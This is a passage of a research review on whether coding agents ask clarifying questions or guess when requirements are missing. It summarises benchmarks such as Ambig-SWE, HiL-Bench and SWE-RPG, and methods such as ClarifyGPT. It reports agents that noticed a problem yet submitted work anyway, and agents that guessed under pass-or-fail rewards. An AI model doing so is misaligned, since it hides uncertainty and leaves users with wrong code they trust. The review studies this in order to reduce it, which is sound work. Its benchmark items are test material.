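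| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% or more | 62% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 31% or more | 55% | above 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 23% or more | 40% | 50% or more |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16% or more | 28% | a third or more |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 5% to 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% to 4% | 5% | 9% |

The study is best known for that largest gain, a relative improvement of "up to 74%" from asking questions. An agent that goes from resolving 23% of issues to 40% has improved by 74%, but by only 17 percentage points. A weak agent that goes from 4% to 7% has improved by about as much in relative terms, but still fails to resolve 93% of issues.

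When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information resolve rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages don't measure how much of the loss the questions recovered, because an agent that learned nothing from asking would still resolve tasks at the rate it did with requirements hidden. For Sonnet 4, that rate was already at least half of the full-information rate.

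Programming ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved far fewer issues than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but both reached up to about 80% of their own performance with complete issues. Asking questions didn't save steps. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it could not, and Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way.

Sonnet 4's result with the details hidden is less certain than the rest because the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues. Without the details, Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried one solution after another, which made running all 500 too expensive.

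### Noticing that something is missing

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the agent that details are missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately tested whether agents notice missing details by giving them a random mix of complete and shortened issues. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened issue and none of the complete ones.

An agent can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to ask a question. A false positive is asking about an issue that was already complete, which wastes the user's time. A false negative is starting to solve a shortened issue without asking anything, which may lead to the wrong code change.

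The researchers tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. The moderate one told it to check carefully and skip questions only if it was sure nothing was missing. The strong one added that success depended on having all the details. Each table cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
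|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

With the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. Strongly urging it to ask cut this to 18% and also reduced needless questions, so the prompt seems to have improved its judgment and not just its willingness to ask. Llama 3.1 barely distinguished complete issues from shortened ones. It asked about 46% of the complete issues and 43% of the shortened ones under the neutral prompt, and stronger prompts made it ask about nearly all of both. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged it more, which is hard to explain.

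Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification with any of the prompts. Its accuracy was still 50% because not asking is correct for every complete issue, so it is useful to look at the two error rates separately.

Accuracy also gives needless questions and missed gaps equal weight, and by that standard Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt comes first, at 89%. But Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt missed half as many gaps, though it asked eight times as many needless questions. If half of all issues are incomplete, as in this test, Sonnet 3.5's behavior is better whenever a missed gap does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless question. A maintainer who loses an hour to a wrong guess and five minutes to a question would easily meet that condition if every missed gap led to a wrong guess.

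The test was easy in one way, because the summaries look nothing like complete issues. They are short and abstract, and they contain little code. An agent could do well by asking questions whenever an issue is brief, but it might then overlook one missing requirement in a long, detailed issue. The test was also strict, because the researchers looked for questions only in the agent's first three turns. They chose this limit because, they say, models that don't engage early rarely recover. But an agent that reads the code first and asks on its tenth turn would count as having missed the gap, and the Sonnet models did read the code first when they had to ask.

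### Three styles of questioning

When the agents had to ask, their approaches differed. Llama 3.1 asked few questions, 2.6 per issue on average, and kept them general. For example, given a summary about a part of the astropy library that fails to handle properties, it asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user didn't know.

DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away and in more detail, averaging 4.6 and 6.0 questions respectively. Some were useful, such as Qwen's question about whether "properties" referred to a specific Python feature. Others were about things the models could have learned from the code, such as how the faulty part currently worked. DeepSeek's questions about implementation were often too technical for the user to answer, so they wasted exchanges.

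The two Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking questions, even though the prompt listed questions as the first step. They asked about four questions per issue, mostly about what the software should do and exactly how it was failing. For the summary about bytes, both asked which method was at fault and requested an example of a failing input.

An agent that explores the code first needs to ask fewer questions, because it can find out which details are already there and ask the user only about the rest.

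To compare how much the agents learned, the researchers turned the agent's information before and after the questions into points in an abstract space of meanings, and measured the distance between the points. A larger distance means that the answers added more. Qwen scored 0.179, Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Llama scored 0.101. Sonnet 4 thus learned nearly as much as Qwen with a third fewer questions. The measure is crude, because it gives an irrelevant detail the same weight as the one that decides the repair. (Which details matter most is a separate problem.)

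The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Qwen, because the extra phase that forced it to ask questions also kept it from exploring the code first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say this change doesn't affect their analysis of question quality, but it may well explain why Qwen asked about things it could have looked up.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

One possible reason agents miss gaps is that the same model has to write the code and monitor its own uncertainty. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separates these jobs. Its main agent explores the repository and edits the code. A second agent, the intent agent, follows the record of the main agent's actions and judges whether the task is missing information.

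The researchers tested this arrangement on an underspecified version of the same 500 issues, using the OpenHands software that Ambig-SWE also used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent version resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. A revised version of the paper added Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, with nearly the same outcome. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, gives the resolve rates for both models:

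| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Shortened issue, single agent may ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, two agents may ask | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Shortening the issues lowered Sonnet 4.5's score by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points, and the pair recovered 14.6, or about 94% of the loss. Kimi remained 3.4 points below its score with complete issues.

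Unlike the agents in Ambig-SWE's interaction setting, these could decide whether to ask, and their choices show some judgment. The Sonnet pair mostly asked questions on tasks where asking made a difference. It asked on 68.8% of the tasks. On the other 31.2%, it resolved 76.9%, while the agent that could never ask resolved 77.6%. These figures imply that where the pair did ask, it resolved 66% of the tasks, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask.

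Staying silent on 31% of the shortened issues would count as a 31% false negative rate under Ambig-SWE's detection test. Most of those silences seem to have been harmless, since the summary and the code together usually gave the agent enough information. A detection score can therefore make an agent look worse than it is.

Kimi was much less selective. It asked questions on 87% of the tasks, averaging 8.7 questions on each, compared with Sonnet's 3.1. Altogether it asked more than three times as many questions as Sonnet but resolved the same share of tasks.

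The single Sonnet agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach, while the pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. This supports the idea that a separate observer notices gaps sooner, but the observer also adds model calls, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

*CONTRA* (2026) later tested this approach on a different benchmark, with newer models including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It reports that the approach often fails to ask necessary questions because the model decides whether to ask. CONTRA's own method did better with all four models tested. The near-complete recovery on shortened SWE-bench issues may therefore not carry over to other kinds of gap.

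### Starting from one short request

Even a shortened issue reads like a written report. In Dialogue-SWEBench, the agent instead starts with a brief message like one someone might type into a chat, and it has to learn the rest in conversation. To write these messages, King and Flanigan had a language model paraphrase the title of each of the 500 issues and remove any critical details. They then reviewed every message by hand and changed 13% of them.

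Their simulated user differs from Ambig-SWE's in several ways. It knows only the text of the issue, so it can't pass on the developers' discussion or the names of the files to change. It has a persona that influences how it replies. It can't run code, and a second step checks each reply and corrects any invented facts or claims to have run something.

The researchers compared three versions of the OpenHands agent, all with a tool for messaging the user. One was the standard version, and one used the interactive setup from Ambig-SWE. The third was their own "schema-guided" agent, which drafts a kind of form for each task. For a bug, the form might have fields for the actual behavior, the expected behavior and the steps to reproduce the bug. The agent marks each field as unknown until it can fill it in from the conversation.

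| | Standard | Interactive | Schema-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

The standard agent rarely sought information, although it could. Changing the agent's instructions raised GPT-5-mini's resolve rate by up to 24.5 percentage points and let it match GPT-5, a stronger model.

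GPT-5 lost ground on easy tasks partly because of how it talked to the user. In one task, which the screeners had estimated would take under 15 minutes, the correct repair was to raise an error on improper input. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 sent a long list, and the simulated user answered only two of its questions and missed the important one, about improper inputs. GPT-5 never returned to that question and wrote code that ignored such inputs, so its repair was wrong.

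A stated assumption can also prompt the user to state a requirement. In one case, a user wanted a function to accept either nothing or a Python set, a type of collection. The schema-guided agent proposed converting any other collection into a set, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. The interactive agent asked which types to accept but not what to do with the wrong ones. It assumed that whoever called the function would supply a set, and it got the task wrong.

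To check that the conversation mattered, the researchers reran the schema-guided agent on 50 tasks with a user who replied to every message that they were unavailable. GPT-5-mini's resolve rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. The two smaller models lost 10 and 12 points, a difference of five or six tasks that could partly be chance.

### Do people leave out this much?

GPT-4o removed more from the issues than people usually leave out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries with SWE-bench issues that developers had flagged as underspecified. The flagged issues contained more code, error messages, file names and links, more detail on how to reproduce the fault, and more half-finished sentences. People who write vague reports often paste in the error message, and an agent can learn a lot from it.

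The researchers reply that some natural issues are just as bare. One in the SymPy mathematics library contains little more than a request for text-based printing of a certain function. They add that the links wouldn't have helped, because the agents had no internet access, and that a conversational style probably makes little difference. Their main defense is their original reason for shortening issues, which is that without a verified complete version, they couldn't tell whether an agent improved because the answers filled a real gap or for some other reason.

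That defense justifies the method but not the size of the effect. RealSWE gives a rough sense of the exaggeration. Realistic prompts lowered agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, while the shortened issues lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 15.6 points. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only indicative.

The loss can also be far larger if the agent can't find the missing details elsewhere. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes short programming problems ambiguous, for instance by asking for code to "organize" a list when the task is to sort it in a particular order. Vaughan reports that a baseline agent solved 89% of the clarified problems but only 9% of the ambiguous ones. An agent working in a repository can often recover missing details from the surrounding code, but these problems come with no existing codebase, so an agent that doesn't ask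 can only guess.

### Have the models seen the answers?

The model may have memorized details that are withheld from the prompt. The issues and their fixes were public long before these experiments, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the Verified set partly because of memorization.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that leaked data may have raised some scores in the hidden setting. In one task, the summary didn't state the correct rule for deciding which century a two-digit year belongs to. Qwen 3 Coder explored little of the code, cited internet standards from memory, concluded that the existing cut-off was wrong and wrote a repair that passed. It could have applied the standards or recalled the repair itself, and its output doesn't show which. The researchers consider such confident leaps unusual.

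King and Flanigan's test in which the user was unavailable raises the same suspicion. GPT-5 resolved 44% of the tasks from one-line requests, after two rounds of editing had removed critical details. Some of that success must come from reading the code skillfully, but a person new to the project would struggle to match it.

Memorization makes withheld requirements look less harmful than they are. An agent has no memorized fix for a company's private code, so withheld requirements should do more damage there, and asking questions should help more. Heavy shortening biases results in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

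### What a simulated user can and can't show

Simulated users make these experiments practical. To run six models on 500 issues with real people, researchers would have to recruit people who knew the issues and would answer thousands of questions about them. A simulated user is cheap and always available. It also has the same information throughout, so when an agent improves after an answer, the answer is the likely cause.

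There is good evidence that simulated users stick to the information they are given. People checked 120 Dialogue-SWEBench conversations, and in 97.5% of them the simulated user stayed faithful to the issue, pursued its goal and claimed no abilities it lacked. Without the step that corrects the simulated user's replies, the share fell to 82.5%. *ClarEval* uses fixed rules to decide whether a question asks about the missing information, and the rules agreed with a language model's judgment in 193 of 200 cases.

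These checks show that a simulated user follows its script, not that it behaves like the person who wrote the issue. That person might be busy or annoyed, misremember the fault, or take until the next morning to reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. They respond that they meant only to supply information in a controlled way, not to imitate real users, and that limiting the agent to three contacts keeps the help within reason.

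A harder objection is that some of the gain in Ambig-SWE's interaction setting may come from information that the person reporting the bug never had. The simulated user had the developers' discussion and the list of files to change, neither of which was in the original issue that GPT-4o shortened. The discussion may contain the solution, which is why King and Flanigan kept such comments from their simulated user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included the file list to see which agents would ask for it, and they point out that users sometimes know more than they write down.

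File locations hardly mattered for the strongest model, Sonnet 4. It obtained them in only 12% of issues and resolved 61% of the others, close to its overall rate of 62%. DeepSeek-V2 obtained them in 31% of issues. It resolved 13% of those but under 5% of the rest, a lower rate than when it asked no questions. The issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but an evaluation that provides file locations probably inflates the scores of weak agents most.

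A simulated user can only repeat what is in its material, so it has to say that it doesn't know when an agent asks about a case the issue never mentions. A real maintainer could think about the case and decide. These experiments therefore don't capture the benefit of questions that make someone settle a requirement nobody had considered.

The largest omission is the time users spend answering questions. Simulated users lose no time by replying, and the resolve rate doesn't fall when an agent asks too much. In *Ask or Assume?*, the Sonnet 4.5 pair asked about 1,050 questions over 500 tasks and resolved 73 more tasks than the agent that couldn't ask, or roughly 14 questions for each additional task. If an answer takes one minute, each extra repair takes about a quarter of an hour of the user's time, which most developers would gladly spend. If an answer takes five minutes, each extra repair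 takes over an hour. The screeners judged that most SWE-bench tasks would take an experienced developer less than an hour, so at that rate many users would do better to fix the bug themselves.

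## Do coding agents notice gaps that appear only once work has begun?

In early 2026, leading coding agents missed most of the gaps that appeared partway through software tasks, even when they were told that a person could answer questions. The best models of late 2026 finish far more of the same tasks, but their published scores don't include how many questions they ask.

### Why some gaps stay hidden at first

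A request can seem complete until the agent opens the code or data it refers to. In one database task, the agent has to filter records by an "overall" rating, but the database has seven rating columns with similar names. Even a careful writer could leave this gap, because they may not know about the columns.

Agents tend to fill such gaps before they write any code. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent decides how to handle each requirement while it explores and plans. The paper's method therefore interrupts the agent just before it starts coding and has it list every requirement it concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and its reason. The agent then checks each choice against the task. The method deals with stated requirements, but a similar list of the agent's guesses about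 unstated ones would let the user see assumptions that the agent would otherwise make silently.

Other gaps appear only after the software is in use. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends two safeguards. Before release, an agent should construct unusual cases in which plausible readings of the requirements lead to different behavior, and ask about them. After release, the system should watch for situations that no earlier decision covers and refer them to a person.

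### How HiL-Bench hides information

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice gaps during their work. Trinh and colleagues, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a collection of plain-language questions that an agent answers by writing database queries in SQL. They chose tasks that top models solve about 90% of the time with complete information. Trained annotators then put three to five gaps, called blockers, into each task, for a total of 1,131:

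- Missing information (42%): a question asks for "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick they must be.
- Ambiguous requests (36%): a question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries belong on the list.
- Contradictory information (22%): a question asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`. Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model, compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool gives only one answer to a question that covers two blockers, and no answer to a question that is too broad.

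The annotators had to make the answers almost impossible to guess or look up. An answer could not appear anywhere in the code, the database or the tests, and it had to be one of many plausible values. They couldn't hide common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess them. The researchers then ran models without the tool and kept a task only if the models passed it at most 5% of the time. They also required at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers, so that they could attribute failures to the missing information rather than the difficulty of the task.

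Under these rules, HiL-Bench contains only gaps for which a guess nearly always fails, so it is a poor measure of how much harm an ordinary gap does. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved more than half of the shortened SWE-bench issues without asking anyone.

To check that the blockers were hidden at first, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions and the question tool, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts work would miss most of these gaps. Ambig-SWE's detection test looked for questions only in an agent's first three turns, so it could not have measured how well agents notice gaps that appear during the work.

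### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either share is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that found the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

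The formula treats every question outside the list of blockers as useless, although a sensible developer might ask some of them. The judging model also makes mistakes. Judged against human labels, it accepted 91% of the valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid.

### What the models did

A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct. The second column shows how often it passed with all the answers supplied, and the third shows how often it passed when it had to decide whether to ask.

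| | Answers supplied | May ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
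| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |

The pass rates are low partly because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 62% chance of finding each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in only 15% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, which is also Opus 4.6's pass rate on the database tasks. The pass rate can therefore fall from 91% to 38% even when an agent finds about three in five blockers.

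Ask-F1 doesn't predict success on the software tasks. Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models on these tasks but the highest pass rate, because needless questions lower Ask-F1 without preventing the agent from finishing.

No model found more than 38% of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about general engineering practice that they fall back on familiar patterns when a requirement is missing. Database questions depend more on an organization's own definitions, so an agent can more easily detect that it lacks a definition of "overcrowded" for a given set of schools.

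### Three ways to fail

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the GPT models usually didn't notice the gap. These models asked between one and two questions per task and otherwise worked confidently from wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, the model built its query on a column called `economic_resilience` that, according to the documentation, did not exist in the live database.

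Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and submitted its work anyway. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary for a general audience, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that it recognized it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. That figure covers only 20 failed database attempts, all made without a tool for asking questions. When they had the tool, all four models still submitted work despite evidence of a problem, in 40% of such failures for Opus, 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 31% for Gemini and 29% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

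Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to ask overly broad questions. It averaged 6.6 per database task, and fewer than half targeted a blocker. On software tasks, Opus had this problem instead, averaging 4.7 questions per task, of which 28% targeted a blocker. The researchers describe the three patterns as stable traits of each model family, but this reversal suggests that the type of work matters too. Some of the apparent vagueness also comes from the tool, because a real colleague would probably give a useful answer to a broad question or ask what the agent meant.

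A real colleague, however, might not supply the missing information. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied planning tasks such as scheduling drivers, in which a person knows facts that the agent's records lack. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, human replies omitted the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The four models studied also had trouble telling which facts mattered. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, but also 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that didn't change it.

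### Later models and everyday harnesses

Scores have risen steeply since the first tests. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the public HiL-Bench ranking from Trinh and colleagues with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%, Grok 4.7 with 76%, GPT-6 Astra with 65%, Gemini 4 Argon with 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59%. These appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task. They aren't directly comparable with the original results, since Opus 4.6 has 38% in the ranking but only 24% in the paper's combined results. But Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 in the ranking, so most of the improvement must be real.

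It is harder to say exactly what improved, because the ranking has no separate figures for precision and recall. A model that asked twenty questions per task could pass as often as one that asked four. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained on them.

The harness can matter as much as the model. All but one of the models in the ranking run in SWE-agent, a research harness, with a prompt that tells them a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve themselves. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that developers use. With default settings, GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks in Codex, compared with 29% in SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Claude Code, compared with 27% in SWE-agent. Codex and Claude Code have tools for asking the user questions, but the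 agents hardly used them. Some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation, which is when many hidden gaps appear.

New instructions helped Codex more than Claude Code. When the researchers told Codex that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it asked 4.7 questions on average, up from 0.5, and its pass rate rose to 53%. Claude Code reached 12% with similar instructions. It responded better to a rule against treating patterns in the codebase as an answer, but never got above 15%. A coding agent's default behavior is therefore weak evidence of what its model can do.

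### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to notice gaps. They had 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each kind of work. The model received 0.3 points for every question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for every irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received points equal to the share of blockers it had found.

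An agent that finds three of four blockers with five questions scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75, or 1.45 points. An agent that finds four of five blockers with 50 questions scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8, or −2.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get for asking nothing. The reward still encourages questions. In a task with four blockers, finding one is worth 0.55 points, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker.

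Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also passed more tasks, although its reward did not depend on completing them. A model trained on only one of the two kinds of task also improved on the other, though the gains were smaller.

The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve. The transfer is good evidence that it didn't just memorize facts about databases. But every training and test task contained at least three blockers, so the model could also have learned that something is always missing and that it should keep asking, a habit that would transfer between domains too. The gain in precision counts against this explanation, though it may partly come from learning which phrasings the judge accepts. Adding tasks with nothing missing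 to the test would settle the question. Other work, such as *Asking What Matters* (2026), rewards different qualities in a question, including its relevance and whether the user can answer it.

### Do ordinary benchmarks teach agents to guess?

Trinh and colleagues blame these failures partly on benchmarks that give lucky guesses full credit. High scores then encourage companies to deploy agents whose judgment nobody has tested.

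*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the formal version of this argument. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" or a request for clarification scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. The paper lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that score this way. It also notes that its theory doesn't cover errors that depend on something outside the prompt, such as whether a question about phones meant cellphones or landlines. Much of what underspecified instructions omit is information of this kind, but the scoring still favors guessing over asking for it.

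A benchmark doesn't train a model, so the argument also needs evidence that training with pass-or-fail rewards changes behavior. Such evidence exists for mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on solvable problems, then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. Training could reduce how often a model declined to answer by more than 80%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" for those, one model's rate of declining rose from 2% to 90% on a test of unsolvable problems. This change usually lowered accuracy on solvable problems by a few points, and it had little effect on the smallest model.

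Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar effect across 20 collections of questions, some underspecified. Two models trained to reason abstained from answering 24% less often on average than the versions without that training. For another model family, the researchers tested a copy saved after each stage of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the models worse at abstaining.

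The closest test with software, in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave a less dramatic result. The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find which functions needed changing to fix a vaguely reported bug, and let it question a simulated user. They scored its questioning by the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session failed if the model gave a wrong answer without asking anything.

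| | Finding the right functions | Quality of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| Rewarded for task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| Also rewarded for good questions and for following user preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 |

Rewarding success alone barely changed the quality of the agent's questions, while the extra rewards raised it by 32 points with almost no loss in task performance. Pass-or-fail training didn't teach the agent to stay silent, though, probably because someone was there to answer. A reward for passing gives an agent some reason to ask when a question can help it pass, but in the original SWE-bench a question can only waste a turn. Training in which nobody replies therefore probably does more to teach agents to guess than the scoring does.

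*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in each task. This would remove the incentive to bluff, but Wu and colleagues found in earlier tests that models often ignored stated penalties. A more direct approach is to include a person the model can ask and to make some tasks impossible to solve without asking.

### Gaps in real requests

HiL-Bench's blockers are realistic, but annotators added them. SWE-RPG, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps real requests as people wrote them and reconstructs what the requests left out. Its 163 tasks come from 31 Python and Java projects and include 113 bug fixes and 50 new features.

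To decide what counts as an unstated requirement, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers at large companies about what they need to know before they start coding. From the answers they derived six categories, including what the software should do, business rules, interfaces with other programs, and naming conventions. Software agents based on GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the repository, the developers' discussion and the accepted change, and listed the decisions the request had left open. Another agent and two of the researchers checked each decision. In the TSV import bug, a typical case, the unstated requirement was to leave CSV import alone. Although requests were about 300 words long, they left an average of between four and five such requirements unstated.

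The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six models from 2026. These 18 combinations resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. A language model then assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and its labels matched people's in 46 of 50 cases. Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure for most combinations, and led to failure in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Coding errors did so in 7.4% to 37.4%, and poor plans in 5.5% to 17.8%.

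Assigning failures to the earliest stage may overstate how decisive missed requirements are. If an agent overlooked a requirement and would also have written faulty code, this method attributes the failure only to the missed requirement.

### Should the agents have asked or read more?

SWE-RPG doesn't directly test this, because its agents had nobody to ask. But several of its results suggest that closer reading would have resolved many of the gaps. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, missed requirements caused 40.5% of runs to fail in Claude Code and 26.4% in Codex. Since neither could ask questions, the difference must come from how the agents explored the code and reasoned about it, apart from some luck.

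The requirements that agents missed most also suggest a problem with reading the code, because a developer can usually learn them from neighboring files. Agents did best on the general purpose and scope of a change, but Codex covered only 42% of the points about code structure and naming, and the same share of those about the meaning of data structures. These figures may somewhat understate coverage if an agent followed a convention without mentioning it.

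Other requirements probably did have to come from a person. About 40% of the unstated requirements concerned what the software should do or the business rules behind it. An agent can sometimes work these out from the repository, as it might from existing tests for CSV import. But the researchers could also draw on the developers' discussion and final code, which the agents never saw, and some requirements may have appeared only there. Researchers could count these by having developers try to recover each requirement from the original repository alone, but nobody has done so yet.

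HiL-Bench excludes every gap that an agent could fill by reading, so an agent tuned to do well on it could ask too many unnecessary questions on real requests. The rule that helped Claude Code most told it not to infer answers from the codebase. Under that rule, it would ask a maintainer about naming conventions that it could see in a nearby file.

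## How can an agent find the questions that matter?

An agent can test a question before asking it by checking whether different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. Developers can also measure which kinds of missing information make agents fail and train a model to ask about those. In 2026, both approaches did better than prompting a model to ask whenever it was unsure. One found about twice as many missing requirements, and the other got the same results with far fewer questions. However, better questions have not always led to much better code.

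### Comparing programs to find an ambiguity

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, started from a simple observation. If a request is clear, several programs written from it should behave alike, even if their code looks different. If they behave differently, the model has probably read the request in more than one way. ClarifyGPT uses this to decide when to ask:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs, and the software makes many more by altering them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
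2. The model writes several programs from the same request, and the software runs them all on the same inputs.
3. If all the outputs match, the request counts as clear, and the user gets one of the programs.
4. If the outputs differ, the software groups the programs by output and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the request could explain the difference and writes questions about it.
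5. The software adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

For example, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify the order. Some programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so ClarifyGPT asks which the user wants. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that questions every request, asked five questions about the same task. One was about which programming language to use, although the request already included a line of Python.

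Ten people tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on a set of 427 short Python problems. It treated 140 of them as unclear and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With the participants' answers, the share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, while GPT-Engineer reached 73.8%. The participants hadn't written the requests, so the researchers showed them tests that revealed what each program should do. Their answers could have passed on details of the tests used to score the final code. But the gain was almost as large on a much bigger set of tests for the same problems, where the share solved rose from 51.5% to 60.2%.

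The method also depended heavily on worked examples in its prompts. Across four benchmarks with simulated users, it raised GPT-4's average score by 7.7 percentage points with three examples per prompt, but by only 0.6 points without examples.

### When bugs look like ambiguity

The main weakness of ClarifyGPT is that programs also differ because of bugs. Suppose a request is clear, but each of five programs has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that changes its output. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In that case, ClarifyGPT would ask the user an unnecessary question. When *CONTRA* tested it with four newer models, only 17% of its questions matched a real gap.

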